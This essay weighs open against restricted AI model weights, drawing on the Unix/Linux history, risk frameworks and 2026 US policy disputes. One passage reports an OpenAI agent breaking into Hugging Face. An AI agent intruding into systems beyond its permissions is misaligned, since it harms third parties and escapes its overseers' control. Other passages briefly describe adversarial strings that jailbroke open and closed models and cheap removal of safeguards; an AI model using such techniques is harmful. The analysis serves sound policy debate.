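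Distillation gives developers another reason for caution. Someone with the weights can produce unlimited output and see any reasoning that the hosted service hides. Developers take this risk seriously with current models. *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회* (송, 2026) reported that OpenAI let SpaceX keep using its models in Grok Build on condition that defences against distillation improved. The success rate for extracting the models' reasoning had fallen from 54 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But a competitor has little reason to distil GPT-4 when it can legally start from a better open model, so distillation becomes a much weaker reason to withhold weights within a year or two.

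Legal exposure may last longer. Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI over the text it used for training, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from that text. If OpenAI published the weights, opponents could search for such passages indefinitely, and a court might treat publication as a new act of copying. Claimants can already ask a court to order OpenAI to disclose evidence, but OpenAI can argue about how much they see. xAI tried to pass some of this risk to its users by making them responsible for clearing any third-party rights in Grok 2. Releasing GPT-4o would carry a further risk, because families have sued OpenAI alleging that the model encouraged relatives to harm themselves, and OpenAI could no longer correct the model's behaviour or withdraw it.

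## Arguments from Unix about open and restricted weights

Both sides of the debate over open weights cite the history of software. Supporters of open weights point to Linux, the free system that overtook the commercial versions of Unix. Their critics accept that open source software has worked well but doubt that model weights will behave like source code.

### Zuckerberg's letter and the Linux comparison

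Mark Zuckerberg compared AI to Unix in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, an open letter that accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He recalled that the big technology companies had each invested heavily in a closed version of Unix. Programmers at first chose Linux because it was cheaper and they could change it. Zuckerberg wrote that Linux later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, and that he expected AI to develop in a similar way.

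Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), a letter which many technology companies signed, praises the open-source programmers of the 1980s for challenging the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. The letter does not name Unix, but Richard Stallman, the best known of those programmers, was writing a replacement for it.

These letters contain two separate arguments. One is that restriction fails because somebody will steal or rebuild whatever a developer withholds. The other is that openness produces better and safer systems. A person could accept either without the other, since restriction might be hopeless even if open models do great harm, and open software might be better even if closed software stays secret for decades.

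### Whether restriction fails anyway

Zuckerberg wrote that a model small enough for a thumb drive is easy to steal and that most technology companies could do little to prevent it. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that he was right about foreign governments. But a spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone, including criminals, so the risk of espionage is a weak reason to publish.

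The argument also requires restriction to fail quickly, which Unix illustrates poorly. The first commercial imitation of Version 6 went on sale about four years after the original, and people without a licence had no complete free equivalent until the early 1990s. AT&T earned licence fees throughout that time. LLaMA is a better example because it leaked within about a week, but Meta had sent the files to outsiders. OpenAI has apparently kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself for more than six years. Competition took almost three years to end that model's value.

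### Whether openness produces better and safer systems

Linux became an excellent system, and its open code surely helped. So did its low price, the spread of cheap personal computers and a lawsuit that held back its closest free rival. Some of the best work on Unix, including much of Berkeley's, took place under AT&T's licences. Berkeley's programmers needed to read and change the source, but their work did not require it to be available to everyone.

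Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* why the benefits of open source may not carry over to model weights. A programmer who finds a fault in open source software can often remove it completely with a patch, which automatic updates deliver to users. A fault in a model may have no identifiable location in the weights, and further training may only make it less frequent. A software patch also usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability that some users want to keep, which gives them a reason not to install it.

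*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to open weights but also describes their limits. Developers of open models generally cannot learn from usage records, as the owner of a hosted model can. Users adapt the weights in different ways, which reduces the savings from everyone using one system. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights. The paper weighs these limits against the privacy of running a model locally and the ability to repeat experiments on it.

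The evidence on safety is mixed. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to produce strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of open weights, since publishing one model exposed weaknesses in others. But the researchers were also outsiders who found and disclosed a fault in closed models, which is the benefit the Microsoft letter describes.

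The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an open Chinese model helped contain an OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face. The case shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but not that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

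### The case for restriction

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. With hosted access, a developer can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them a copy. A developer who hands over a copy cannot take it back if the model proves more dangerous than expected, and cannot be sure that the first recipients will not pass it on.

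Shevlane also doubts that a developer can publish just enough of a model to allow only its good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried that it would produce offensive text, they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model.

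Safeguards on published models are similarly easy to remove. Seger and colleagues noted that a user could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. They did not want developers to restrict every model. They accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level, but expected some later models to be too risky to publish "at least initially". Developers could release those in stages and publish the weights once society was better prepared.

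The value of such a delay depends on how fast defenders work. A few months may be enough to find and fix many software flaws. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that biology could be much worse, because an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while the defence would take years. In that case, a delay of a few months would achieve little by itself, and a developer would have to withhold the weights for much longer.

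### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues reply that people should judge open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and older tools already pose. For example, an open model that gives someone facts about a virus may add very little risk if those facts are already on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to assess the risk added by open weights. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. They examined seven studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of this analysis. They concluded only that the studies had not shown that open weights increased the dangers, not that the dangers were imaginary.

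Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about two threats. Open image models had made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and the added risk was considerable. They judged the added risk to be low for programs that automatically find software flaws, because hackers already had such tools and, in early 2024, the group knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this purpose. Some of them worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models, but the conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time.

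It depended on several assumptions, including that defenders would have better tools than attackers and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between them. Models in 2026 weakened both assumptions. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The committees added that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

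They also described breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This sort of evidence was missing in 2024, but it does not isolate the effect of open weights. Earlier attacks used Claude, a hosted model, so a hosted model might have worked for this attacker too.

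The committees concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their own example implies a gap of about five months, which is not much shorter. During those months, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had better tools than anyone relying on open weights. Part of the reason for Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate therefore still holds, but it holds because Anthropic restricted its model.

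If only added risk counts, the first open model to reach a dangerous level adds most of the risk, and the developer of every similar later model can say that its release changes little. This is a fair argument for publishing GPT-3, but it does not support publishing a model with an ability that no open model yet has.

### Differences between Unix source and model weights

Someone with an unlicensed copy of Version 6 could run a small operating system, and AT&T might lose a fee, whereas weights that help people attack hospitals or make viruses can injure people who have no connection with the developer. A restriction meant to protect income can succeed even if a few people evade it, since most large companies will still pay, but a single person who evades a restriction meant to prevent an attack may be enough to make it fail. Unix is therefore a closer precedent for Mistral's commercial licences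 than for Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview.

Weights also spread much faster than photocopies of the Lions book did, so the owner has less time to respond to a leak.

People who obtained the Unix source could read it and use its ideas in their own programs, but model weights are mostly unreadable. Outsiders therefore learn less about building the next model from leaked weights than they learned about operating systems from leaked source code. But they can use the model's abilities immediately, even if they understand nothing about how it works.

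The cost of hardware limited the spread of Unix because, in the 1970s, a suitable PDP-11 cost far more than a university licence. Model weights vary more in the hardware they need. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could then run on rented processors for about $4 an hour. At that rate, an attacker who needs only a few good answers can spend very little.

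One capable programmer could write a small Unix-like kernel, as Tanenbaum and Torvalds both did, but only a few companies and governments can afford to train a leading model. Restriction is therefore more effective against individuals than it was for Unix. It gives much less protection against rich competitors, who have produced comparable models within months. Training costs also fall over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model equal to GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later.

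The owners of Unix and of AI models also had different motives. AT&T, a regulated monopoly, had no software business to protect when it began licensing Unix, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models. Sceptics quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) thought Meta was giving models away because it had entered AI late and wanted to weaken the companies ahead of it. Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark in 2026 fits that suspicion, although Meta may also have had safety reasons.

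Many programmers and companies maintain Linux, and none of them can close it, whereas an open model's successor usually depends on one developer's willingness to pay for training and publish the result. Company motives therefore matter when comparing open models with Linux. The House Homeland Security Committee says that newer Chinese licences make some large users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If access were restricted, people could keep the weights they already had but might not get newer ones.

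### Leaks that nobody hears about

Famous examples give a distorted picture of how often restrictions fail. Suppose developers share 100 models privately and five leak. Journalists will write about the five, and someone who relies on news reports may conclude that private sharing nearly always ends in a leak.

Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers on terms much like those for LLaMA, but no leak of it seems to have become widely known. OPT-175B was far larger than the smaller LLaMA models and less useful for its size, so fewer people would have wanted a copy. Demand for LLaMA was part of the reason it became famous, and also made it more likely to leak.

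Among the models whose weights a developer shared with selected outsiders, LLaMA, Miqu and Stable Diffusion leaked, while OPT-175B, the larger versions of GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 apparently did not. Three out of six is a high rate, but the rate among all privately shared models is probably lower, because historians and journalists are more likely to notice a model if it has leaked. Few leaks of weights have come to light since 2023, when Seger and colleagues expected them to be frequent, partly because the files were small and easy to share.

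The opposite error is also possible, because some thefts and private copies never become public. These matter less when a restriction is meant to limit commercial use than when it is meant to keep a dangerous model from a hostile state.

Selection bias also affects the argument for openness. Linux is the free operating system most people remember, but the GNU project's own kernel, the Hurd, was also free and open and never became widely used. Showing that openness usually produces better systems would require counting projects like the Hurd as well as Linux.

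### The American dispute of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before foreigners could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Shevlane had recommended keeping this kind of control, but its use also gave customers a reason to prefer weights that nobody could switch off.

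The government was more hesitant about Chinese open models. A panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies. The administration held off on adding them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models, and officials looked again at ways to discourage its use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists cybersecurity warnings and restrictions on government purchasing among the options. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that a full ban on downloadable weights could be almost impossible to enforce. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but people could still download its models.

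In the industry letter of 24 July, a response to these discussions, the signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opposed "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among them. Many had a commercial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the processors that run them. Google and OpenAI also signed, but signing did not commit them to publish anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that both still depended on closed models.

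Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would stop law-abiding American businesses, but not criminals, from using the models. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and said that testing should settle the matter. Amodei and the signatories both opposed a ban but disagreed about how much to assume before a model is released.

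The White House chose voluntary tests and exempted open models from them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and the government might review open models later if they improved sharply. The exemption is reasonable if open models always trail closed ones that the government has already tested. But if an open model advanced unexpectedly, a review after its release would come too late to recall the weights.

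Congress has focused on competition with China. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' report of 20 November recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models companies use, and penalising illicit distillation.

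AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published the same day, says that officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service but says most of its AI work runs on American models. Reuters could not tell whether the proposal was gaining support. Officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing the Chinese developers, so in late November American companies could generally still download and use those developers' weights.
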